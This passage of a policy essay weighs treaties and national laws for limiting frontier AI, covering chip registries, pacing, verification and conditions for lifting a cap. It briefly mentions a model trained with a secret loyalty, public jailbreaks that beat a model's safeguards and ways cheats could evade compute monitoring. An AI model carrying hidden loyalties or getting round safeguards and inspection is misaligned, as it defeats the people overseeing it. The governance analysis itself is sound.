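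The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the model for this exchange. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology and could expect help with it. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to work towards disarmament. These terms can appeal to a state that wants nuclear electricity but not weapons.

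That exchange relies on a distinction between civil and military programmes. Most power stations use uranium enriched to about 3–5%, while bombs usually need around 90%, and an inspector can measure the difference. AI has no equivalent, since civilians and soldiers use the same chips and often the same models. A promise to use imported chips only for civilian purposes would therefore be nearly worthless.

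AI Frontiers adds that a somewhat better AI model is only somewhat more useful, whereas acquiring even an old nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner. States that accept a limit on AI therefore give up part of their economy and conventional military strength, while most signatories of the nuclear treaty gave up one type of weapon. The article also compares the nuclear regime to an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. It questions whether chips meet this condition, given large-scale smuggling and the progress of Chinese manufacturers.

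Belfield has a reasonable answer on supply. Each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. In 2026, Chinese companies went to some trouble to rent American chips in Malaysia, so they evidently still wanted them. But the Chinese government left hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong, which suggests it would not accept foreign inspections to get chips of that kind, though newer chips might tempt it more. The offer is much more likely to work with Brazil or Indonesia, which have no comparable chip industry. Both countries, along with Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, now need American licences for advanced chips under the November rule, so Washington could make certified regulation a condition of those licences without waiting for a treaty.

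The lack of a line between civil and military AI also matters less to Belfield's bargain than the nuclear comparison suggests. His agency would check that companies declared their largest training runs, guarded the weights and tested models before release. Inspectors can assess all of this without knowing who the customers are or deciding whether a model is peaceful, and the rules reduce misuse whether the customers are civilian or military.

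These measures do little about dominance or war. A fully certified state could use its imported chips to overpower a neighbour, and a civilian regulator might never review a model that an army trained in secret. The joint project would make matters worse from China's point of view, because Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the project's last phase. He thinks an allied project would be less adversarial than a national one. That is probably true for the allies, but a Chinese planner would see the world's strongest AI developers merging while their governments decided who else could have chips.

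Belfield notes that governments moved to regulate mainly because they feared AI would help malicious people make cyber and biological weapons. But the threshold he sets for the first institution, 10²⁶ FLOP, would rise over time. That suits a rule aimed at frontier models, but it would eventually let a small company train a model that could help make such weapons without notifying anyone. The bargain would therefore delay misuse but not prevent it.

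### Sharing without spreading the danger

Atoms for Peace and similar programmes also show the risks of sharing technology. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada could stop its nuclear cooperation afterwards but could not take back what India had learned. A government that gave away the weights of a dangerous model could not take them back either, and copies could reach thousands of other people within a week.

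Sharing weights therefore reduces the risk of dominance but increases the risk of misuse, at least for models that could help with mass harm. Weaker models add little misuse risk, and publishing their weights helps everyone who fears depending on a foreign supplier. A treaty could allow publication of any model that passed tests for biological and cyber misuse, and require hosted access for the rest.

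Hosted access solves most of the misuse problem but leaves the recipient dependent on the provider. A treaty could reduce this dependence by limiting suspensions. The provider could block a dangerous function immediately, but would have to keep other functions running, give its reasons to an independent panel within a few days, and restore full access after two weeks unless the panel agreed to a longer suspension. Under these rules, the Commerce Department could still have acted on the evening of 12 June, but foreign hospitals and programmers could have kept using Fable for most purposes.

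The provider could still break the clause and cut off access. A recipient would be safer with a second host in a country that was unlikely to join the same embargo. That host would need its own copy of the weights, guarded as well as the original, so the number of hosts should stay small. Two or three well-guarded copies would give dozens of countries an alternative supplier, with far less risk of a leak than if every country had its own copy.

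Shared access would suit countries that want to use advanced AI but do not expect to build it. It would do much less for China, which would not run its army or intelligence services on a model hosted in the United States. The same would be true for the United States if China hosted the model. A limit on the ratio of the two countries' chips, like the one in the H200 policy, would address what each fears more directly. The limit would have to be part of an agreement, because otherwise Washington could change it unilaterally.

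## When national regulation is enough

A government can regulate the AI companies on its own territory without anyone else's permission, and many optimists about alignment think such regulation is enough. Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, so those two governments could regulate most of them. If a legislature sets a bad threshold, it can amend the law the next year, whereas changing a treaty takes the consent of governments that may benefit from the mistake. A global treaty could also take years to negotiate and, like the MIRI draft, be hard to leave. If the officials in charge of a treaty abused their powers, no higher authority could stop them.

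The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity in March 2026, also makes the practical argument that a national regulator can be a neutral referee. Before training a more dangerous model, a company could show its safety evidence to officials who do not compete with it and would keep its secrets from its rivals. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which does not build aircraft, certifies them this way. An international agency would have to employ people from both the United States and China, and each government would expect the other's people to pass what they learned to their own government. The two countries might then have to share all their methods or merge their projects, and Carlsmith worries that merging them would concentrate power.

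Carlsmith also thinks governments can enforce limits on research much better at home than abroad. A serious law deters most people, but American officials could not easily tell whether China was running a secret project. He is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international limits, but still fairly pessimistic about it.

A law that is easy to correct is also easy to weaken. Outsiders can correct a rule only if they can read it. In August 2026, the White House met with the leading AI companies to end confusion about how it would regulate frontier models, but the government kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

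### Reach, lag and cost

A national law can prevent a harm by itself if it reaches everyone who could cause it. It can also work for a time when some of those people are abroad, provided they are far enough behind. For example, a government that wants a six-month delay does not need the consent of foreign developers who would take a year to catch up.

A government can also adopt a rule whatever other countries do if the rule hardly slows the companies it covers. For example, reporting accidents to a regulator takes some staff time but does not make a company's models any worse. Such a rule will not stop an attack from abroad, but other governments can also adopt it without slowing their companies much, so it may spread without a treaty.

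The main problem with using national law to prevent misuse is its limited reach. Congress can make American developers guard their weights and check their customers, but it cannot stop a foreign company from publishing a similar model. Open models trail closed ones by only months, so national safeguards on models may not protect anyone for much longer than that. National rules that protect the targets of attacks stay useful for longer. A country that makes its hospitals patch their software is safer regardless of who trained the attacker's model. DNA screening is an exception because it requires nearly every country to take part.

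National law is much better suited to stopping a company from dominating its own country. Fist and Khan note that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If automated research sped up progress, even that short head start could leave a company far better than everyone else at hacking or persuasion. A legislature could limit how long a company may keep such a model to itself, and would not need China's agreement to do so.

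No national law can protect a country from domination by another state. Carlsmith thinks governments that doubt the alignment risk might still agree to an international limit to keep one nation from seeking military supremacy. But he does not assume that such limits make power less concentrated overall, since some would put one coalition in charge of everyone else's AI.

A law that slowed American companies would make war less likely only if Chinese officials could verify that the companies were obeying it. Those officials would have no right to inspect a laboratory, and they might suspect that the Pentagon had a secret project the law did not cover.

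### The dispute over going first

In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One signatory, the policy writer Dean Ball, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, according to comments quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Senator Bernie Sanders went further and told three companies to pause at once, reminding them of their promises to stop if their models became too dangerous.

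The letter leaves open whether the United States should slow down before China agrees to. Scher and colleagues expect that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months. The AI Futures Project, like ChinaTalk, thinks Chinese developers would slow down if they had less to copy or steal. It estimated in August 2026 that the United States led by four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted.

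The difference depends on how fast a follower can move without a leader to follow. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead at its normal speed. If regulation cuts the leader to a fraction *s* of that speed and the follower moves at a fraction *f* of it, the follower catches up after *L* ÷ (*f* − *s*) months. By then, regulation has delayed the leader by *L* × (1 − *s*) ÷ (*f* − *s*) months. The table assumes a six-month lead.

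| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Months until the follower draws level | Months of delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Normal | 6 | 6 |
| Half | Normal | 12 | 6 |
| Stopped | Half | 12 | 12 |
| Quarter | Half | 24 | 18 |

If the follower keeps its normal speed, a leader that stops or slows down gains a delay equal to its lead. It can gain more only if the follower slows down too. The AI Futures Project's figures imply that Chinese developers working alone would progress at one-third to two-thirds of their present speed, which is plausible but untested. The last row is probably too optimistic, because a leader that keeps moving also keeps producing work that the follower can copy.

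A government that wants a longer delay needs more partners. The AI Futures Project thinks domestic pacing could gain at most a year or so. Scher and colleagues think the next country would catch up within a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. Carlsmith estimates that a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years if the compute needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months. A year's delay would help a health ministry stockpile masks, but it would be much too short to build vaccine factories.

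The AI Futures Project also argues that the present race may not preserve the American lead. If American companies cannot keep Chinese spies out, China may get each new model soon after the companies build it. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead when the most dangerous models arrive. This is a good argument for any government that fears theft, whatever it thinks about alignment, but it works only if security improves during the delay.

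The United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. That should reassure Americans who fear Chinese domination, but it makes the slowdown less reassuring to Chinese officials, because they would know that American restraint was likely to end just as their own companies caught up.

Some people would go first anyway. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom Zvi quotes, thinks the situation is dangerous enough for a single laboratory to stop, and that stopping would make it easier for others to follow. His case depends heavily on fear of the AI itself. The economist Samuel Hammond would first organise the American companies, with an exemption from competition law so they could agree on delays, and turn to China later. The exemption matters because plaintiffs have already sued companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's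 *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A statute requiring every company to slow down would avoid this problem, because the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

The AI Futures Project suggests several forms for such a statute. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers. A milder version would reserve about 70% of that power for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish. Congress could instead let companies automate their research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier, or set a maximum level of risk and pay independent assessors to estimate the risk.

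The project designed these rules to guard against misaligned AI, but the nine-month rule would also help prevent a company from dominating everyone else, because the public would probably have a model before its developer could use it to speed up research. The limit on risk is less suitable because it relies on the assessors' judgement, and a hostile government could use it to punish a company it disliked. A fixed share of computing power that was the same for everyone would be harder to abuse in this way.

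### Preparing without committing

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, are not sure that slowing AI development would do more good than harm. They still want the government to be able to slow it, partly because an unprepared government might react to a crisis with something worse, such as a ban on all new data centres.

Fist and colleagues therefore set five criteria for preparatory policies. A policy should cover only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. It should not slow the spread of existing AI. It should have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, if the feared risks are small. It should not put cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage. It should not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

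None of the 23 proposed measures would commit the government to slowing anything. The first is for companies to publish more about how far they have automated their research. The second is for Congress to require reports on accidents and on how companies manage the risks of automation, and to protect employees who expose problems. Other measures would build expertise within government, develop ways to verify agreements with rivals, and strengthen society's defences.

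Most of these measures would reduce the United States' lead only slightly. Fist and colleagues want general technical facts published, but they argue that the leading companies in both countries probably already know them. They would also let companies keep recent breakthroughs secret. A government could adopt these measures without believing in any particular danger.

The measures to extend the American lead over China are harder to justify as harmless preparation. A reader of the first article pointed out that a longer lead seems to require the rapid progress that pacing is meant to slow. Better security or export controls could extend the lead without speeding up American research, but export controls may also make China more afraid of an American breakthrough.

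If slowing down became necessary, Fist and Khan would set thresholds for dangerous automation and encourage companies that crossed them to move staff and computers to other work, such as improving safeguards or building tools for medicine. This would limit development, but more narrowly than a cap on all large training runs.

### What the laws require

The European Union has gone further than the American states. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer has to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine such developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn.

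Foreign companies have to comply with the EU AI Act if they want European customers, so the law can reach well beyond Europe. But it does not cover military AI, and a company that uses a model only inside its American offices can largely avoid it. The Act might therefore have little effect on the world's most dangerous model if that model is never sold in Europe.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest developers have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while in Europe a company with €50 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of €1.5 billion. According to Crowell & Moring, California has since created a process for validating AI auditors.

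New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's original version would also have forbidden companies to release models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed this ban. Illinois's SB 315 adds safety audits, so regulators there don't have to rely on companies' own descriptions of their precautions.

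SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is a promise rather than a law. On 29 September 2026, they agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and assistance with biological weapons, have internal teams check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and report to independent board committees. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

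In December, the companies agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates will make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, though the companies are still setting their own standards.

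| Rule | What it restricts | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Sale and use in the EU, with duties to disclose and reduce risks | Military AI and models that companies never offer in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | No development or use; it requires disclosure | Smaller training runs, federal agencies and foreign states |
| New York's RAISE Act | No development or use; it requires disclosure | Smaller training runs, federal agencies and foreign states |
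| Illinois's SB 315 | No development or use; it requires disclosure and audits | Federal agencies and foreign states |
| White House Accord | Nothing by law; companies promise controls and audits | Companies that did not sign, or that later change their minds |

None of these rules limits how capable a model may become. The California and New York thresholds, like the one Belfield proposes, will also eventually miss smaller companies whose models can help with an attack.

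The rules also leave a large gap in protection against a coup. An employee who discovered that someone had trained a secret loyalty into a model might be able to report it under California law. But no state can tell the US Army whose orders its AI should obey, and the EU Act doesn't cover military systems.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of catastrophic risks from models that they use only internally, and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The bill also provides for audits (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The government would therefore learn about dangerous models before the public could use them, but Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

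### Whether competition erodes national rules

People who want a treaty reply that national rules will not last. The rules give foreign competitors an advantage, so companies lobby against them, and a government that fears falling behind gives in.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the US Justice Department sued to stop it. Before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notifying people. The privacy group EPIC says the change removed important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In Utah, a bill that would have made frontier developers publish safety plans passed a House committee without dissent. It then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

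The industry also says differing state laws are expensive. One trade group claims a single national standard would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

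However, attempts to override state AI laws have become weaker. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on these laws from a budget bill. In June 2026, a House draft proposed a three-year freeze, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced the next month, would have blocked new state duties only on transparency about risks, audits and incident reports. In November, its Democratic co-author proposed letting states keep any law that protects people more than the bill does.

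Voters may also punish politicians who weaken the rules. The author of the failed Utah bill beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to bring the bill back. He may have won for other reasons, but opposing the White House on AI did not stop him from winning.

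In November 2026, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. It also reports that the revised FRONTIER Act may add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. The bill's Republican co-author had not accepted the changes, and the new majorities are too small to override a presidential veto.

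So far, the rules that have survived mostly require companies to disclose information or undergo audits, which costs them little compared with delaying a model. The rules that politicians removed in Colorado and New York were stricter. No American law has capped training or slowed automated research, so nobody knows how long such a law would last. The pressure to repeal it would probably be greatest when Chinese models were about to overtake American ones. A treaty would help then if it let American companies see that their Chinese competitors were under the same limit.

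## Drafting one treaty for parties with different reasons

Governments may want the same limit for different reasons. Suppose four governments are negotiating a treaty. One fears misaligned AI, another terrorists, another domination by a rival, and the fourth an unintended war. Before they argue about the treaty as a whole, a drafter can ask how each government would view each obligation in it.

### Eight obligations and four reasons

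In the table, "required" means that a government with that reason would have little cause to sign a treaty without the obligation. "Harmful" means that the obligation would make the outcome that government fears more likely.

| Obligation | Misalignment | Misuse | Dominance | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Required: inspectors must find every large cluster | Helpful: but small groups need fewer chips each year | Required: nobody can limit a gap without measuring it | Required: shows how fast a rival could break out |
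| Declared training runs | Required: inspectors must know which runs to check | Helpful: regulators learn which models to test | Helpful: reveals a runaway lead early | Required: corrects false alarms |
| Incident notices | Helpful: early evidence that models disobey | Helpful: warns the next targets | Irrelevant: nobody reports his own coup | Helpful: shows that an attack was not official |
| Weight security | Helpful: keeps strong models from secret projects | Required: a thief can remove safeguards | Harmful alone: protects the leader's advantage | Helpful: lengthens breakout time |
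| Use bans | Irrelevant: a model with its own goals may ignore them | Required: states must stop harmful uses at home | Helpful: where courts can enforce them | Helpful: can protect nuclear command systems |
| Numerical cap | Required: nobody can test reliably for danger | Helpful: until costs fall | Helpful against a runaway lead, harmful if it freezes an existing one | Helpful if breakout is slow, harmful if it is fast |
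| Research ban | Required: unless openness would help alignment more | Helpful: but out of proportion on present evidence | Harmful: followers cannot catch up through better methods | Helpful: lengthens breakout time |
| Access-sharing | Irrelevant: but may attract signatures | Harmful if it spreads weights, irrelevant if hosted | Required: by states that cannot build their own models | Helpful: gives the weaker side less to fear |

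The registry, the declarations, the incident notices and the use bans have no harmful entry, so all four governments could accept them. Not all four would be satisfied, because a government that fears domination would learn how far behind it was but get no help catching up.

Weight security and access-sharing each harm some party if adopted without the other, but reliable hosted access reconciles them. A drafter could put the promises to secure weights and to share access in one article, so that no government could accept one and refuse the other.

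The cap is harder to trade, because a government that fears misalignment will insist on it, and one that is already behind will want something in return, such as a limit on its rival's chips. The research ban is harder still, because even people who fear misalignment disagree about it.

### What one inspection system could cover

Barnett argues that governments need largely the same monitoring to steer or slow AI as to halt it. A government that only wants developers to use certain safety techniques still has to know who is training which models. If he is right, the four governments could share the cost of one inspection system even while they disagree about the rules.

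*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives this claim some support. It considers rules as different as safety tests, limits on military models and promises to share a country's best model. For nearly all of them, inspectors have to find out which models, data and code a developer used, and can then run whatever test the rule calls for. They also have to make sure that nobody is secretly doing large-scale computing in known or hidden data centres.

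But to check a limit on how many chips a country owns, inspectors only have to compare its declarations with the results of a search for hidden clusters. They don't need to know what the chips are doing, so they don't have to examine code or customers. A limit on the ratio of two countries' chips, which suits governments that fear domination or war, would therefore be less intrusive to verify than a cap on training.

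The size of the clusters a treaty covers also affects how hard it is to verify. Baker and colleagues deal only with activities that use thousands of AI chips for months. They warn that a rule covering tens of chips would require inspectors to check that nobody had secretly assembled 100 high-end gaming cards, which have about the power of 33 H100s. By that measure, the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s equals about 48 gaming cards. Inspectors verifying advance notice of giant training runs could ignore a cluster that small. Barnett's claim is right about large data centres, but inspectors enforcing a long halt would also have to look for small clusters and keep track of researchers.

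Barnett acknowledges that governments may have little need for comprehensive monitoring of training runs if they rely mainly on legal liability, or on companies reporting the results of their own safety tests. A government worried only about misuse might reasonably choose such rules and ask why it should pay for inspectors in data centres. The other parties to the treaty could pay its share, or offer help with something it values more, such as DNA screening.

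### What inspectors could establish today

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check large-scale computing. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. A complete version of any one might be enough by itself, and several together would compensate for each other's failures.

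How much these methods compensate depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and spies each have an independent 40% chance of exposing a violation. The chance that at least one exposes it is then 78%. But if a government frightened its engineers into silence, both the whistleblower programme and the interviews could fail, and the chance would drop to the spies' 40%.

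Governments could start using the human methods fairly soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade the technical ones until engineers have developed them much further. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms and reaches a similar view. Cloud companies' billing records, power readings, trade data and physical inspections are all usable now. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators trying to disguise their work. On-chip FLOP meters and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model still need research.

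The tools rivals would most need for a treaty are thus the least ready. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip tools would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide enough use. If work began in January 2027, they would be ready between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035. By then it may be too late to insist on them, because the few countries that now control advanced chipmaking lose that control by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one.

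A treaty signed now could give fair assurance about how many chips a country has in large data centres, but much less about what a hostile government is doing with them. Verifying a precise FLOP cap would depend for some years on inspectors, informants and spies. This is another reason to prefer a limit on chips where one would serve the purpose.

The inspection system would also suit some reasons for the treaty better than others. To keep chips easy to track, Barnett would restrict small buyers' direct purchases and encourage them to rent computing power from large cloud companies. A government that fears domination would see this as making small countries dependent on a few companies.

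A government that opposes a halt would object for a different reason, that inspectors would make a halt easier to impose. Barnett does want governments to have the option of a halt. The treaty could require separate ratification of any cap and forbid inspectors from using their data for other purposes. That would reassure some governments, though the inspectors would still know where the chips were.

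### Whether to give a reason

The preamble of the MIRI draft states that the parties are alarmed that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". A government that expects alignment to succeed would find it hard to sign a treaty containing that sentence, even if it agreed with many of the articles. The simplest solution is to leave the sentence out.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the result an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Two judges who disagree about the purpose of punishment can still agree that a particular sentence is too long. In the late 1940s, the philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of human rights, on condition that nobody asked them why. In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed such an agreement for AI policy between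 people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about its long-term risks, since both groups want some of the same policies.

More governments can sign a treaty if each can support it for its own reasons. One could tell its voters that the chip registry protects against terrorism, another that it protects against a foreign monopoly, and both could be sincere.

The drawback appears when the text does not settle a case. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, governments and courts have to interpret a treaty in the light of its purpose. Suppose the treaty restricts training, and a company sets a million copies of an existing model to work on AI research. Governments that fear misalignment or domination would say that this defeats the treaty's purpose. A government worried about misuse might see no problem, since the copies all refuse to help terrorists.

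The technical body would have trouble even with routine updates. If the treaty doesn't say whether a FLOP threshold is aimed at a fixed capability or at the frontier, the body cannot know whether to lower or raise the threshold.

A treaty could also list every reason. The preamble to the 1963 test ban mentioned both the arms race and radioactive contamination. The treaty moved American and Soviet tests underground, which reduced contamination much more than it slowed the arms race. A list may attract signatures without ensuring that the articles serve every reason listed.

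The treaty would do better with a general preamble and a stated purpose for each article. The purpose of the article on weight security could be to keep dangerous models from terrorists, and that of the article on chip numbers to stop any state from gaining a decisive lead. A government can accept that another government needs an article for a certain purpose without sharing that purpose. In a dispute over an article, the parties would at least know which fear it was meant to address.

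### Conditions for loosening the limits

Disagreement about a treaty's purpose causes the most difficulty when someone wants to lift a limit. A treaty can include a relaxation condition, which loosens its limits once the parties have met it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for such conditions in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of them specified an achievement that would end the treaty. Their exit clauses mainly covered states that wanted to leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose.

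Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. A condition should be accurate, meaning that it tracks whether the danger has fallen, even when companies can make money by appearing to meet it. It should be verifiable, so that there is no doubt about whether the parties have met it. It should preserve enough national sovereignty that governments will sign and comply. It also helps if a similar condition has worked in an earlier treaty.

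Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that the parties fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Finke expects governments with weaker fears to give more weight to the last three criteria, so the four governments in the example might disagree about the ranking as well as the conditions.

An expiry date is easy to verify, but the danger may be as great on that day as it was at the start. Companies that expected the limits to lapse would also prepare to race. The limits could instead end after a period without serious accidents, but that is weak evidence that a more capable model would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose. The parties might also disagree about which accidents count. One database that Finke cites lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed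 to malicious actors. A government worried about misuse would welcome a fall in that number, but one worried about misalignment would learn very little from it.

Progress in safety is the most accurate condition, but it can be hard to judge. Finke describes a trial in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards. They often got harmful answers, but none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result might have loosened its limits too soon.

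Finke recommends postponing the relaxation conditions because good ones are hard to write in advance. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If the parties could not accept the proposals by the end of that period, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

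A party could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, and the parties should be able to respond if an outsider starts building one. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice and the surrender of large chip clusters. These requirements would make a sudden breakout much less likely, but a government unsure about joining would find Finke's terms easier to accept.

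### A dispute in the fifth year

Suppose that in the treaty's fifth year the experts certify a method for aligning very capable AI. State A, which signed because it feared misalignment, votes to lift the cap on training, but State B refuses because it signed out of fear that A would dominate it.

B has a good reason to object, because the experts' result gives it more to fear from A. Until the experts announced that result, A might not have dared to build a much more capable system, because the system might have turned on its makers. Now A can expect it to obey. Finke anticipates that governments might reject an expert verdict because they weigh the risks differently from the experts, and nothing the experts discovered about alignment would answer B's objection.

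Under both the MIRI draft and Finke's plan, whether the cap stays depends on the voting rules, not on whether B's fear is justified. The MIRI draft requires consensus in the Executive Council for changes, so B can keep the cap in place indefinitely if both states are members. If B is not a member, it can make recommendations, but the council is free to ignore them. Under Finke's plan, A can end the cap by rejecting every proposed condition and refusing an extension.

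General treaty law would not help A much if B could block the change. The Vienna Convention lets a state withdraw because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it. The change must also remove an essential basis of their consent and radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. The parties foresaw that researchers might solve alignment. If the treaty never mentioned misalignment, A would also struggle to prove that it was an essential basis of anyone's consent.

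A better treaty would have had both a cap on training and a limit on the ratio of the two states' chips from the start. Suppose A has chips equivalent to three million H100s and B has the equivalent of one million. The treaty could end the cap once the experts certify an alignment method and A has no more than one and a half times as many chips as B. A could meet the second condition by transferring 600,000 chips to B, which would leave A with 2.4 million and B with 1.6 million. The limit on the ratio would stay in force after the cap ended.

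A might find the 600,000-chip term too demanding, but it would have known the term before it signed. The number also protects A from a partner that keeps raising new fears. Finke warns that somebody may work to keep the limits in place after AI has become safe, and B would have a motive to do so if the cap was holding back a stronger competitor. Inspectors could check the ratio more easily than experts could judge alignment.

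Each additional condition for ending the cap makes it less likely that the cap will ever end. If the parties also required progress against misuse, and each of the three conditions had an independent 50% chance of being met by the fifth year, the chance that all three had been met by then would be one in eight. An optimist who agreed to a short cap for one reason could find that the other parties' reasons had made it almost permanent. Attaching each condition to the obligation it concerns is safer. A delay in publishing weights could then end when hospitals had repaired their software, regardless of the chip ratio.

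### Stages, triggers and separate protocols

Governments that cannot agree on a cap can also postpone it. Scher and colleagues offer a staged version of their treaty that begins with transparency and confidence-building and adds restrictions as political support grows, which they note is how arms control has usually developed. An optimist could sign the early stages and refuse the rest, but a pessimist would worry that the later stages might never come, or might come after chips had spread too widely to track.

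Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a conditional treaty in 2025. Developers above a compute threshold would face strict oversight, including audits of their models and security. A network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. Governments would decide in advance who could order a pause, so they would not have to negotiate one during an emergency.

This design suits parties worried about misuse well, because auditors can test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen. It is less reassuring to the MIRI drafters, who doubt anyone can tell in time which model is dangerous. It could also worry a government that fears war, since a rival close to the trigger might hide its progress or hurry to finish before the auditors arrived.

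Finke's plan reverses the order of the treaties that protect the ozone layer. Governments first promised to study the problem, in the Vienna Convention of 1985, and accepted binding limits on emissions two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would impose limits on AI at once and work out later how to relax them, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins. This is sensible if the parties already think the danger is grave, but few optimists would accept the cap before learning how it might end.

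The original ozone model looks more promising for governments with different reasons. Scher and colleagues expect that governments would divide the contents of their draft among several agreements, as they did for nuclear weapons. A framework treaty could contain the registry, the declared training runs, the incident notices and the use bans. One protocol could cover weight security and access-sharing, another the chip ratio, and a third the cap, with or without a research ban. Each protocol would state its own purpose and conditions for ending.

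Only states with very few chips might join the cap protocol. A drafter can guard against this by having it take effect only once states with 90% of the world's AI computing capacity have ratified it. The United States and China are each thought to have more than a tenth of that capacity, so the cap could not begin without both, and neither would have to stop before the other.
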